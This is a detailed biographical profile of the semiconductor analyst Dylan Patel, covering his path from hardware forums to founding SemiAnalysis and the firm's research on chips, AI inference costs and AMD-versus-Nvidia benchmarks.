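# Dylan Patel: from hardware forums to founding SemiAnalysis

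## Learning about chips on internet forums, up to early 2020

Dylan Patel is an American semiconductor analyst who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis in 2020. He is its chief executive and chief analyst, according to the company's biography of him, SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*, and the firm has a staff of about 90. People who follow AI cite SemiAnalysis because it estimates figures that chipmakers and cloud companies seldom disclose, such as how many chips of each kind a company makes in a quarter and where they end up. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls it one of his most-cited resources in an endorsement on the firm's website. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Patel by name at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, according to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026).

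### The industry that Patel studies

The semiconductor supply chain consists of the many companies involved in making a chip. Chemical firms supply materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating applied to a silicon wafer before a machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Toolmakers such as ASML, in the Netherlands, build those machines. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories, so they pay a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Other companies produce memory, and packaging firms join memory and processor into a single part that fits into a server.

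An AI accelerator is a chip that trains or runs AI models. Some companies design chips for that purpose, as Google does with its TPU. Nvidia adapted its graphics processors (GPUs), originally made for video games. Drawing a picture requires the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and a neural network needs much the same kind of arithmetic.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and datacenter companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts four: Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Latent Space, a publication and podcast for AI engineers, put Google's AI infrastructure spending at $180 billion and Amazon's at $200 billion in its notes to a February 2026 interview with Dylan Patel.

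Little of what buyers and investors want to know about this chain is public. Factories guard their methods. In an October 2024 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, described TSMC's manufacturing recipes as highly secret and the result of years of research. The work is also so specialized that insiders often know little about steps other than their own. Dylan Patel gave the example of an engineer who knows how hydrogen fluoride etches a surface at each pressure and temperature but may know nothing about the finished chip.

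Patel said in a June 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that research papers are of limited help in learning about the chip industry because they describe new methods and leave out what factories are doing today. He says he learned by asking people at conferences which companies supply which others, what a chemical costs and how much of it a tool uses.

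Details like these can move a lot of money. Patel's favorite example is a story he heard at a chemical conference in Japan from a man whose father had worked in the industry in the 1980s. The only factory in the world that made a certain chemical burned down, and memory prices doubled or tripled. The story is third-hand, and the chemical and factory are unnamed, but it is plausible because a production line stops when any necessary ingredient runs out, even a cheap one.

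Timing makes this information even more valuable. Hyperscalers commit to datacenter space years before it earns revenue, and the bottleneck keeps changing. According to Latent Space's summary of Patel's view, the constraint was advanced packaging in 2023, datacenters and electric power in 2024 and 2025, and chip factories from 2026. A company that learns of the next shortage six months early can order before its competitors, and an investor can buy shares in the companies that supply what will be scarce.

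### A broken Xbox and the forums

Patel started learning about chips as a hobbyist. He grew up in rural Georgia, where his immigrant parents owned the motel the family lived in and later a gas station across the street. He worked in the family business without pay, and he told Sequoia Capital that because of this upbringing, he always looked at a gadget's economics as well as the gadget itself.

By his account, Patel became interested in hardware when his Xbox 360 broke. He had begged his parents for the console, got it for Christmas, and bragged about it on the phone to an older cousin who was due to visit. Then it failed. Early Xbox 360s had a manufacturing defect that owners called the "red ring of death", after the red lights around the power button. Patel tried remedies from internet forums, including wrapping the console in a wet towel and something called the penny trick. These didn't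 help, but opening the case and shorting the temperature sensor did. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the repair held until Microsoft's recall.

The ages in this story are about a year off. Patel says he got the Xbox 360 when he was eight. He also says he put up the first two SemiAnalysis posts on his 24th birthday, in May 2020, which means he was born in May 1996. His later ages fit that date. In October 2024 he said he was 28, and in April 2026 The Information gave his age as 29. Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in November 2005, when someone born in May 1996 was nine. The discrepancy is minor, since people often misdate their childhoods and Patel told the story in 2024 and again in 2026 with the same defect, cousin and fix. But it is a reason to treat the other ages in the account as approximate too.

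Patel told Sequoia Capital that by age 12 he was constantly reading and posting on forums, and that he became a volunteer moderator on Reddit, which was absorbing many of the older independent forums. Moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and settle quarrels, so they read much of what other members write. Patel lists communities for Android, Apple, Google and computer hardware among those he moderated, and others about Intel, Nvidia, AMD and building PCs among those he followed.

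Patel was 12 from May 2008 to May 2009, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. To moderate an Android community at 12, he would have had to start within about seven months of that phone's release. That is possible, but starting at 13 or 14 would fit the rest of the story just as well, and he sometimes says only that he moderated as "a tween and teenager".

Dylan Patel learned about consumer electronics on the forums over many years, without a plan. He started with games and moved to phones, which he learned to root (take full administrative control of the software) and underclock (run the processor slower than its rated speed). He then returned to games, spent a while on telecoms, and moved on to datacenters because they had the most advanced hardware. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he read every comment and technical post about each new generation of mobile chips, and that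 he also read up on the history and on who supplied whom. He read engineering textbooks too, which he pointed out anyone can buy. When he got something wrong, other users rudely corrected him, and he credits more than ten years of this for the improvement in his writing.

In one argument from those years, Patel combined engineering and accounting in a way that later became SemiAnalysis's style. Many forum users preferred AMD's graphics cards, and Patel had bought one himself because it gave more performance for the price. But he argued that Nvidia had the better technology because it got more performance and better power efficiency from a smaller chip, and that it therefore earned a better margin.

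A chip's size affects its profit margin because a factory charges by the wafer, so the cost of each chip depends on how many good ones fit on it. Suppose a wafer costs $5,000 and each chip sells for $100. If the wafer yields 100 large chips, each costs $50 to make and the gross margin is 50 percent. If a smaller design yields 150, each costs about $33 and the margin is 67 percent. Smaller chips also lose less to defects, because a speck of dust that ruins one chip ruins a smaller share of the wafer. These margins matter to shareholders and to anyone wondering which company will have more money to spend on its next design, though not to a gamer choosing a card.

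The claim is too simple as a description of the whole period. In 2008, the processor in Nvidia's GTX 280 was more than twice the size of the one in AMD's Radeon HD 4870. The order reversed at the top of the range in 2012, when Nvidia's GTX 680 had a smaller chip than AMD's Radeon HD 7970 and was slightly faster in most games. So the argument fits Patel's later high school years much better than the age of 12, and he says such debates continued throughout his teens.

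### College, chip stocks and a job in risk

Patel told Sequoia Capital that he left college with "a few degrees" in subjects unrelated to semiconductors. He described the work to Dwarkesh Patel as data science. *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), a profile from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, makes a selling point of his having neither a prestigious degree nor a background in chips. The claim about chips needs some qualifying, because although he had no formal training in the field and mentions no job in it, he had been reading about it for roughly ten years by the end of college.

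As a student, he posted less and followed the stock market more. He earned his first wages from internships at 18 or 19, and he put money into semiconductor companies. He says he has read their earnings reports since he was 18. Companies that make manufacturing tools appealed to him most, because he reasoned that every other advance in electronics depends on their machines. Patel had therefore invested in the chip industry and commented on it anonymously for several years before he published anything about it under his own name.

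After college he lived briefly in Minnesota. He also kept bees for about a year and a half, which he confirmed when the host of Latent Space brought it up. The episode's notes describe beekeeping as a former career, and place it in Georgia in one line and Minnesota in another. Patel did not say where the hives were or that he made a living from them.

Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that his job was working on simulations of hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires for a financial company. Firms build such models because there have been too few past disasters to price the risk of future ones. A model generates thousands of imaginary storms or earthquakes, calculates the damage each would do to a given set of properties, and uses the results to estimate how likely a loss of any particular size is. Patel said he had told job interviewers that he did AI, when he was really doing multivariable regression,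 a standard statistical method that predicts one quantity from several others.

In 2024 he said he had held this job for three years. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that he had been a "quant", or quantitative analyst, for two years at a small firm that dealt in risk. The descriptions are so similar that they almost certainly refer to the same employer, which he didn't name in either account. The two-year figure also appears on the AI Engineer conference's 2026 speaker page, but the page is based on Patel's own story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

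Both figures, two years and three, may be right. Patel says that he "quiet quit" in 2020, which ordinarily means staying on the payroll while doing as little as possible. An American student born in May 1996 would normally finish a four-year degree in the spring of 2018. If he started work then, two years would bring him to the spring of 2020, when he stopped caring about the job, and three years to 2021, when he may have formally left. He has given no dates that would confirm this.

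Patel says he lost interest because of a dispute over pay. He told Sequoia Capital that he had found a way to exploit a mispriced risk in the market and had made the firm, he thinks, well over $10 million without exposing it to loss. Someone else took the credit, and he missed out on a bonus. The firm later corrected his pay, but by then he no longer trusted it. This is only Patel's side of the dispute, the company is unnamed, and the sum relies on his memory.

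### What is left of the early record

Throughout this period, Patel wrote about chips on an anonymous blog, which he ran for many years, and on an anonymous Twitter account. He also made some YouTube videos. Before 2020, readers from outside the hardware business, some of them investors, had begun paying him small sums to explain the industry to them.

Hardly any of this can be checked. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that most of the old material was removed from the internet at his request, including copies at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves web pages. He was entitled to ask, as many adults would like to do with what they posted at 15. But nobody can now check how good his early analysis was, whether he made the case for Nvidia's margins at the time, or how often he recommended a stock he owned. Dated posts under his public handle, dylan522p, or an old list of moderators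 that includes it could still confirm parts of the Reddit story, but not the work he did under other names.

The remaining evidence is Patel's own recollections, which date from 2024 and later, when he was already well known. They agree on nearly everything except ages and lengths of time, and most of what they describe is ordinary enough to believe without documents. The idea that repairing a games console as a boy put him on the way to running a chip research firm calls for more caution. Patel is wary of it himself. He told Latent Space that he "can spin a narrative" in which his interests at eight and at 12 led straight to his present work, but that at the time he saw no clear path and simply took the next step.

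## From an anonymous account to a paid newsletter, 2020 to mid-2022

When the Covid lockdowns began in 2020, Patel went to stay with his brother in Nashville, expecting to be there a few weeks. He had stopped caring about his job in financial risk, and he spent the time trading shares and posting about chips even more than usual. Someone he argued with online then published the real name behind his anonymous account. Patel later told Sequoia Capital that he was scared and posted nothing for about three weeks. Then he asked himself why he cared, started a blog called SemiAnalysis under his own name, and published two articles there on his 24th birthday.

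Patel told Latent Space a different story in February 2026. He said Doug O'Laughlin, who also wrote about chips, kept asking why he was posting anonymously on WordPress and urged him to use his own name, move to Substack and charge. He didn't mention the exposure. The two stories are consistent if the exposure led him to use his name in 2020 and O'Laughlin's advice led him to move to Substack and start charging in 2021. That is the most likely order, but both accounts come from Patel, years after the events.

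### Two articles about chipmaking tools

In SemiAnalysis' *Moore’s Law is Dead for DRAM and that is Great for SemiCap* (2020), Patel argued that manufacturers could barely shrink DRAM any further, and that toolmakers would profit. DRAM is the working memory in phones and computers. For decades, each generation stored more data on the same area of silicon, so factories could meet much of the growth in demand without processing more wafers. Patel wrote that density had not even doubled in the previous five years.

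If demand for memory and memory density both grow 20 percent a year, the number of wafers stays the same. If density grows only 5 percent, factories have to process about 14 percent more wafers every year, which requires new buildings and machines. Patel named five companies that would sell those machines: Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, KLA-Tencor and Tokyo Electron.

The article is about 250 words long and cites no sources, but its main claim has held up. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that density only doubled over the previous decade, compared with growth of about a hundredfold per decade when it doubled every 18 months. The article's claim was not bold, since Patel himself wrote in 2020 that it would shock nobody who followed the field. He was less convincing on prices. He blamed past price spikes on the end of scaling, but the factory fire in his favorite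 story raised memory prices in the 1980s, when density was still growing fast. By February 2026, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) were writing about the "inevitability" of memory's booms and busts.

The other article, SemiAnalysis' *LAM Research (LRCX) Dry Deposit and Resist*, was about photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that factories normally apply as a liquid and spread by spinning the wafer. Light shining through a patterned mask changes parts of the coating. A rinse then removes either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and what remains acts as a stencil for the next step. On the most advanced chips, the lines are so thin that they can collapse during the rinse. Lam had announced a dry process that avoids the liquid. Patel thought it could become a business worth several billion dollars by the end of the decade, and told investors to be "very wary" of Tokyo Electron, which dominated the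 wet process.

It took years, but Lam Research did find a buyer. In a press release from around the start of 2025, it announced that a leading memory manufacturer had adopted its dry resist. Patel had expected memory makers to wait until the technology was proven on processors. He was early, at best, about Tokyo Electron, which by his own count still had the entire market for machines that apply and develop resist for the newest lithography in November 2021. He also made a beginner's mistake in the article when he wrote that the solvent reacts to light. The solvent only carries the chemicals that do, and most of it is gone before the exposure.

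Patel now says the two articles are "not that great" but were the best writing about semiconductors on the internet at the time. His criticism is fair, but his claim that they were the best is hard to accept because sites such as AnandTech and WikiChip were already publishing much more detailed work.

A footer on each article gives the original date as 22 May 2020, which matches Patel's story about his birthday. He added the date himself when he later republished the articles elsewhere, but nothing contradicts it, and it is the best founding date for SemiAnalysis. The footer also includes a warning that the firm's clients and employees may hold positions in the companies mentioned. Patel had favored toolmakers' shares since college, and in both articles he told investors that toolmakers would do well, but the warning is too general to show whether he owned any such shares.

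### Consulting from a truck

In mid-2020 Patel left Nashville with a tent that fit on the back of his truck and spent about six months driving from one national park to the next. For three or four days a week he worked for clients from motels, where he negotiated a rate of about $30 a night. Four nights a week cost him about $500 a month, so he could manage on an irregular income. On weekends he read textbooks in the parks and listened to audiobooks about semiconductors and AI while hiking. He then traveled in Latin America for about a year.

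Patel's clients were mostly people outside the hardware business who needed to understand it, and they had found him through his posts. He told Dwarkesh Patel that they included venture capitalists, stock-market investors, and companies asking about parts of the supply chain several steps from their own. The jobs had paid very little before 2020. When demand picked up that summer, he decided to charge far more, arbitrarily by his own account, and clients kept coming. He has given no figures, but his advice could have been worth much more to clients than his fee. If a fund has $20 million in a chip stock, advice that saves it from a 5 percent loss is worth $1 million, so the fund will not care much whether the adviser charges $500 or $5,000.

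He published much less than his talk of constant posting suggests. Only six articles from 2020 survive in the blog's archive, though he may have left others behind when he changed platforms. In one, *Mediatek Stands to Gain the Most from the New Cold War*, he considered a new American rule that stopped TSMC from making Huawei-designed chips. Of the five large companies that designed the main processors for smartphones, Huawei could no longer get its chips made, Apple kept its own for itself, and Samsung mostly did the same. That left Qualcomm, an American company, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one. Patel reasoned that a company with close ties to the Chinese Communist Party would choose MediaTek.

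That August the United States extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so MediaTek could not simply take over Huawei's orders. Patel had picked MediaTek for the wrong reason, but the company still grew quickly, in part because rival Chinese phone makers that bought its chips took customers from Huawei.

### Tesla's Dojo chip

Patel's August 2021 articles about Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla was building to train its self-driving software, show in more detail how he worked. He started with a photograph that Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, had posted of a Tesla part with 25 chips in a square grid. In SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Day Supercomputer Chip Teaser*, on 4 August, Patel matched the part to a TSMC research paper about a way of packaging many chips together on a wafer-sized base. He also noticed that there seemed to be no separate memory chips. He called this speculation,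 but it fitted Tesla's presentation on 19 August well.

Patel was thrilled the day after the presentation. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo* contains the sentence "My mouth is salivating" and has a headline giving Tesla a roughly tenfold advantage. Tesla's own figures didn't support that. The company claimed four times the performance of Nvidia's hardware for the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt, and a fifth of the floor space, which cannot combine into more than a fivefold saving on hardware, electricity and space together. Patel did add that he was skeptical and would wait to see the machine in use.

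Five days later he published a much more critical article on SemiAnalysis, *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*. His main objection was that Dojo had too little memory. Each D1 chip has 354 small processing units with 1.25 megabytes of memory apiece, or about 443 megabytes per chip. The full machine of 3,000 chips would have about 1.33 terabytes. Tesla was talking about models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. At the usual two bytes each, one trillion parameters fill two terabytes before the machine stores any of the other numbers that training requires. Tesla had devised a one-byte number format to save space, but even that would leave little room for those other numbers.

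Patel had other doubts. Tesla had one tile of 25 chips running in a laboratory and no complete system. It had not finished the connections between tiles, and its engineers admitted they had not solved the software problem. Tesla planned to have the full system in 2022, but Patel told readers to expect a delay because its cars had been so late. He wasn't worried about the cost of designing a chip for only 3,000 units, because he thought getting to robotaxis even six months sooner would be worth many times the price.

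Patel was right about the delay. SemiWiki's *Tesla Dojo D1 Chip* dates the first pilot systems to 2023 and full-scale racks to 2024 and 2025. In June 2023, *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) still described Tesla's in-house AI infrastructure as very small. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, but Elon Musk said in January 2026 that work on a successor would resume.

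The chip's lack of memory was also a real weakness. TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* likewise notes that the D1, unlike competing chips, had no connection of its own to external memory. When a reader later asked how the analysis had aged, the reply on the SemiAnalysis site was that much of it "came true", citing "big delays" and a new memory interface chip. The interface chip is weaker evidence than the delays. Tesla detailed it at the Hot Chips conference in 2022, according to ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*, but Patel had already listed interface processors among the parts Tesla announced in August 2021. Tesla may have planned all along to attach memory that way, in which case he underestimated the system by counting only the memory on the D1 chips.

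Patel also wrote that another chip company had helped design the D1. He said he was not free to name it, but hinted that informed readers could identify it. One reader pointed out that Patel had mentioned rumors about Broadcom in his article three weeks earlier. Readers had to take his word for the partnership, as they often would later when he relied more on private sources.

### Substack and the photoresist article

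SemiAnalysis started on Patel's own site, though profiles often say it began on Substack. Patel says his first blog "was not a newsletter", and the archive supports this. Below the Substack copy of the DRAM article, a reader welcomes him to the platform. According to the reply, he is republishing articles from his own site and will later post in both places. In a 2024 copy of SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap*, the index of articles on Substack, even the two from May 2020 appear under 2021. A more recent copy lists them under 2020, so someone evidently changed the dates to match the originals.

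The move therefore happened in 2021. The Dojo articles carry the same footer about first appearing on his own site, which suggests that the site was still his main outlet in late August. By 18 November he was selling an article on Substack. He most likely moved between those dates, though he could have opened the Substack account earlier in the year. The firm later left Substack for a time, and Patel marked its return in October 2025 with a live video with the platform's chief executive (Patel and Best, 2025, *Dylan Patel’s SemiAnalysis is back on Substack*).

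He already had some readers to sell to. That autumn the phone news site PhoneArena covered his analysis of Apple's latest iPhone processor in *Apple's A15 Bionic has no major CPU improvements*. O'Laughlin kept telling him to charge, but for a long time he refused. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he changed his mind because somebody failed to pay for a report. He put a paid article about photoresist on the blog, went to bed, and woke up to 40 paid subscriptions.

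He didn't give the title, but the subject and date fit *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (Patel, 2021), published on 18 November. It returns to the contest from his first day of blogging, with far more detail. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and each particle of this light carries about 14 times as much energy as one from the older machines. The same dose therefore contains about a fourteenth as many particles, so chance has more effect on where the resist reacts, and the edges of the lines come out rough. A factory can increase the dose, but every wafer then spends longer in a machine that costs about $150 million.

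A more sensitive resist would ease the problem. Lam claimed that its dry resist halved the necessary dose. Tokyo Electron and the Japanese chemical company JSR claimed a 38 percent reduction with a new metal-based liquid resist, which would also work in upgraded versions of the machines factories already owned. Patel noted that Lam had compared its future product with its rivals' current ones. He also worked out that the defect rate Tokyo Electron advertised, 0.1 per square centimeter, came to about 70 defects on a standard wafer, and that TSMC's next process would use EUV more than 20 times on each wafer.

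All of this was free. Patel wrote that it was too early to name a winner, then offered paying readers more data on the likely outcome and its financial consequences. Engineers could learn from the free part, but investors had to pay for what they most wanted. Forty subscriptions wouldn't have replaced his consulting income, but he could sell the same conclusion to any number of readers, while each consulting job took more of his time. He kept publishing partly paywalled articles on packaging, datacenters and AI chips.

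### Forty conferences a year

From about the end of 2021, Patel also went to roughly 40 conferences a year, which he could do because he still had no fixed home. He preferred technical meetings to trade shows, and went to events on circuits, lithography and AI research. He told Sequoia Capital that the chemical conference in Japan where he heard about the factory fire had about 300 Japanese attendees, and that the only English speakers were about 20 people each from ASML, TSMC and Intel.

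The hardest conferences to follow were those of SPIE, a professional society for optics. He says he understood only 10 percent of what he heard the first time he went. He read up on the subject, kept in touch with people he had met, and understood about half the next time and three-quarters the time after that. He also talked to the speakers, and he thinks they were glad to explain their work because most were much older than he was and rarely met a young person excited about their field.

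Information from these conversations was valuable to clients because it was hard to get elsewhere, but it was also hard to check. An engineer might be wrong, or might want to make an employer's product look good. Patel could compare what he heard with earnings reports and other engineers' accounts, but his readers usually saw only his conclusion.

Readers could still challenge him in public, and he answered some of them. Under one SemiAnalysis article, a reader asked about MediaTek's announcement of a modem for mmWave, the fastest kind of 5G, which seemed to contradict what Patel had written. He dismissed it as "Fluff PR" and replied, without giving a source, that actual shipments would start at the end of 2022. By then he was covering more of the industry than one person could follow closely, and in mid-2022 he began to hire specialists.

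## From newsletter to research firm, mid-2022 to 2026

Patel's first two employees were people he had known for years on Discord. He found the third through the newsletter. In one article he argued that memory makers would be the biggest losers from AI, because AI servers used much less memory than ordinary ones, and at the end of the paid section he mentioned that he was hiring. A reader who had worked at a hedge fund, and was about to move to Japan with his wife, took the job. Patel tells the story in Zhang Yaqi's *Latest SemiAnalysis Interview* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a podcast from July 2026. The article's argument has not held up, since Patel says in the same interview that he expects AI to keep memory scarce for years. He also says the new hire changed the business. The firm started building financial models and selling reports and datasets as well as the newsletter.

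By Patel's count, the staff grew from two to seven between 2023 and 2024, to 20 by early 2025, to 60 by 2026 and to 90 by that July. Figures from other dates mostly agree. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2024 that the firm had 14 people. Coconote's *Dylan Patel's Personal Journey* (2025), a machine-made summary of an interview, gives about 26 in August 2025. The firm had 85 people in April 2026, when The Information profiled Patel, and he said 90 in June. The count is less clear for 2023 and the second half of 2025. Three hires in 2022 do not fit a staff of two in 2023, and growing from 26 to 60 in a few months would be very fast, unless the interview took place well before its summary appeared.

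About half the staff are engineers. Patel says they include people from the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, from Intel, TSMC and Nvidia, and from the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon. One used to work on models at OpenAI, and another built a power plant in Kazakhstan. The other half are former hedge fund employees and people whose posts on Twitter or Discord impressed him. He told Sequoia Capital that the two groups argue constantly, with engineers defending the cleverest technology and the finance people asking what it costs. The largest research team now covers datacenters, energy and industrial equipment rather than chips.

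Doug O'Laughlin, who had urged Patel to charge for his writing, now works with him at SemiAnalysis. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Dylan Patel and Doug O’Laughlin*, Ben Thompson asked them about the chip industry and their "big plans" for the firm, which suggests that O'Laughlin helps run SemiAnalysis as well as writing for it.

### What clients pay for

The firm's main products are databases and forecasts that it calls models. The SemiAnalysis website lists more than a dozen research products. One covers the output of AI accelerators and the high-bandwidth memory they need. Others cover datacenters, chip factories, the tools inside them, networking equipment, and the cost of running an AI cloud. Clients can also buy a breakdown of the parts and power use of an Nvidia server rack. The firm also sells consulting, and its customers include hyperscalers, AI labs, private equity firms and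 large corporations, according to Coconote's summary.

AMD's sales in 2024 are an example of why someone would pay for this. Many investors expected the company to sell $6 billion to $8 billion of datacenter GPUs that year, because they knew roughly how much packaging and memory it had arranged to buy. AMD raised its own forecast from $4 billion to only $5 billion. SemiAnalysis says its accelerator model had shown early in the year that Microsoft was disappointed with the chips and was not ordering more. A fund with that information could have sold its AMD shares before the disappointing forecasts. However, SemiAnalysis described this success afterwards, and only its clients know what the model showed at the time.

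Newsletter subscriptions are the smaller part of the business. The Information reported that SemiAnalysis expected revenue of $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million. To earn $100 million from the newsletter alone, at $500 a year, it would need 200,000 paying subscribers. It had about 250,000 subscribers, most of whom read for free. According to Coconote's summary, most revenue came from data and consulting by 2025.

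Patel has not confirmed the forecast. When a Sequoia partner mentioned a rumor that revenue had already passed $100 million, he replied, "It's as accurate as the information is. You never know," which may be a pun on the publication's name. His remarks about costs allow a rough check. In July 2026 he said the firm was spending on AI models at a rate of $11 million a year, up from less than $100,000 the previous November, and that this was more than a third of its combined spending on AI and staff. That puts the combined figure somewhat under $33 million a year. A firm with $20 million in revenue could not pay that for long without outside money, so revenue has probably risen a great deal, though it could be well short of $100 million.

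In September 2026 SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, a New York firm that writes about investment themes, for an undisclosed price. Citrini had about 260,000 Substack subscribers, according to Dong Jing's *SemiAnalysis Acquires Citrini* (2026), a Wallstreetcn article based on Bloomberg's reporting. That is slightly more than SemiAnalysis had in the spring, although many people probably read both. Patel said he wanted to expand the firm's research, and called traditional research companies clumsy and slow. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, remains its chief executive for now.

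### The cost of an AI search engine

Most people who know SemiAnalysis have never seen its databases and know it from articles that were at least partly free. One of the first to reach a wide audience was about Google. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft added the same kind of model to its search engine, Bing. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated what it would cost Google to answer every search with such a model.

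They first estimated what Google earned per search. Their sources put its traffic at about 320,000 searches a second, or roughly ten trillion a year. Search revenue in 2022 was $162.45 billion, or 1.61 cents per search. They assumed that search had the same profit margin as Google's services business as a whole, about 34 percent, which would mean that each search cost 1.06 cents to provide and made a profit of about half a cent.

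They assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users, who each got 15 responses of about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They based the model's size on GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had published, and calculated that OpenAI needed 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. At $1 per GPU per hour, the hardware cost $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents for each of the 195 million daily responses. Ten trillion such responses a year would cost Google about $36 billion and take up most of the profit from search.

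In the article, Patel and Ahmad described the headline's scenario, $30 billion of Google's profit "evaporating overnight", as a "fun thought experiment" that would never happen, because the calculation assumed no improvement in hardware or software. They listed their assumptions and asked readers to challenge them. News outlets repeated their figure for ChatGPT's daily cost, usually rounded to $700,000.

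The 2023 estimate depended heavily on the assumed length of the answers. In a follow-up article, SemiAnalysis counted the tokens in 84 real answers from Bing's chatbot and found an average of about 350. If costs fell in proportion to length, that change alone would cut the $36 billion to about $6 billion. The estimate was reasonable for what ChatGPT cost that winter, but it was a poor forecast of what would happen to Google. Google has since put AI-written answers above many of its search results, and the profit margin of its services business rose to about 40 percent in 2024. Patel now says the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about 60-fold a year.

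### The leaked Google memo

Three months later, SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo that it did not agree with. An anonymous person had shared the memo on a public Discord server and given permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, printed the text on 4 May after removing links to Google's internal pages. They said that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they had verified it was genuine, but they did not explain how.

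The memo argued that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, overtook both. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked to the public earlier that year, and outside developers were improving it quickly. If free models became nearly as good as private ones, neither company would have a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that keeps rivals out.

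The same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Leaked Google document* (2023) that the source was vague but the memo looked real, and called it the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Two articles in Fortune (2023) confirmed that it was genuine. The first, published the next day, identified the author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, and reported that Google employees had shared the memo thousands of times. The second said that it had appeared inside the company in early April.

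Sernau was right that open models would improve fast, and SemiAnalysis now tests several of them every day. His conclusion about moats has proved less accurate. By Patel's account, Anthropic, which keeps its models private, was earning at a rate of more than $50 billion a year by mid-2026, with a gross margin above 70 percent. SemiAnalysis was therefore right to disagree with the memo, but it got far more attention for publishing the memo than for its objections, which only subscribers could read.

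### Testing AMD's MI300X

AMD's MI300X looked better on paper than Nvidia's H100. In a common 16-bit number format, it could in theory perform 1,307 trillion operations a second, against the H100's 989 trillion. It also had more than twice as much memory, and a cluster of them cost less to own. SemiAnalysis spent five months of 2024 testing whether customers would get that performance when they trained models. In December, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen reported in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024) that customers would not, and compared judging chips by their specifications to judging cameras by their megapixels.

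The testers started with matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a language model. They used matrix sizes from one of Meta's Llama models, repeated each multiplication many times and took the median. The H100 reached about 720 trillion operations a second, or 73 percent of its advertised speed. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47 percent. That made it 14 percent slower than the H100, although its advertised speed was about a third higher.

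They also timed the training of four language models, one of them cut down to a few layers. Nvidia's chips trained all four faster than AMD's chips did with AMD's publicly released software. When the testers linked two servers, the H100 was 10 to 25 percent faster, and they expected the gap to widen with more servers.

They mainly blamed AMD's software. PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building neural networks, has two commands that should multiply matrices at the same speed. On AMD's chips one was much slower, because it used a library that AMD had not tuned for the MI300X. Even the figure of 620 trillion required a special version of the software that an AMD engineer had assembled by hand. That version took about five hours to build, while Nvidia's software needed one line of code.

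Both companies saw drafts and could suggest corrections. AMD asked the testers to delay publication so that they could include an experimental version of its software, and they agreed. With that version, the MI300X beat Nvidia's chips on both Llama models at 16-bit precision. The testers published the result but told readers to judge AMD by its public releases, since almost no customer would build experimental software from source code. They also disclosed two mistakes in their test program, which they had fixed before rerunning everything. The findings are more credible than most of what SemiAnalysis publishes because other engineers could download the code and repeat the tests.

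AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted the firm within hours. Patel and his engineers presented their findings to her on a call the next morning, and she and her staff questioned them at length. The Decoder (2024) reported, citing Patel, that the meeting lasted 90 minutes and that Su acknowledged the gaps in the software.

Four months later, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) listed what had changed. AMD had added MI300 chips to PyTorch's automated tests, which catch bugs before a release. It had also started a program to work with outside developers and adopted SemiAnalysis's code for its own training benchmark. SemiAnalysis was describing its own influence, and Patel had said in December that AMD already had many improvements in development. But the article also reported that an AMD engineer had thanked SemiAnalysis staff at a meetup for getting the test machines.

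SemiAnalysis has since made its first verdict on AMD sound harsher than it was. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) recalled giving AMD "a 0% chance" of closing the gap with Nvidia, but the 2024 article said AMD could become competitive in training if Su invested more in software and testing.

### InferenceX

After testing the MI300X on training, SemiAnalysis spent six months comparing AMD's and Nvidia's chips on inference, which means running a finished model. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* that the better chip depended on the task, though they had expected a simple answer. The results also went out of date quickly. Patel told Sequoia Capital that most of the software libraries involved change about twice a week, so a chip's speed may be different by the time a long study appears.

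In October 2025 the firm therefore launched InferenceMAX, a benchmark that automatically runs the leading open models on each type of chip every day, using the latest software. Anyone can see the results on a free dashboard. The firm had renamed the benchmark InferenceX by February 2026, when *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presented a new version.

The benchmark measures the trade-off between how fast each user gets an answer and how much the hardware produces in total. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes time, but it can use one read to generate a token for each of many users. Serving users together this way, called batching, raises total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token.

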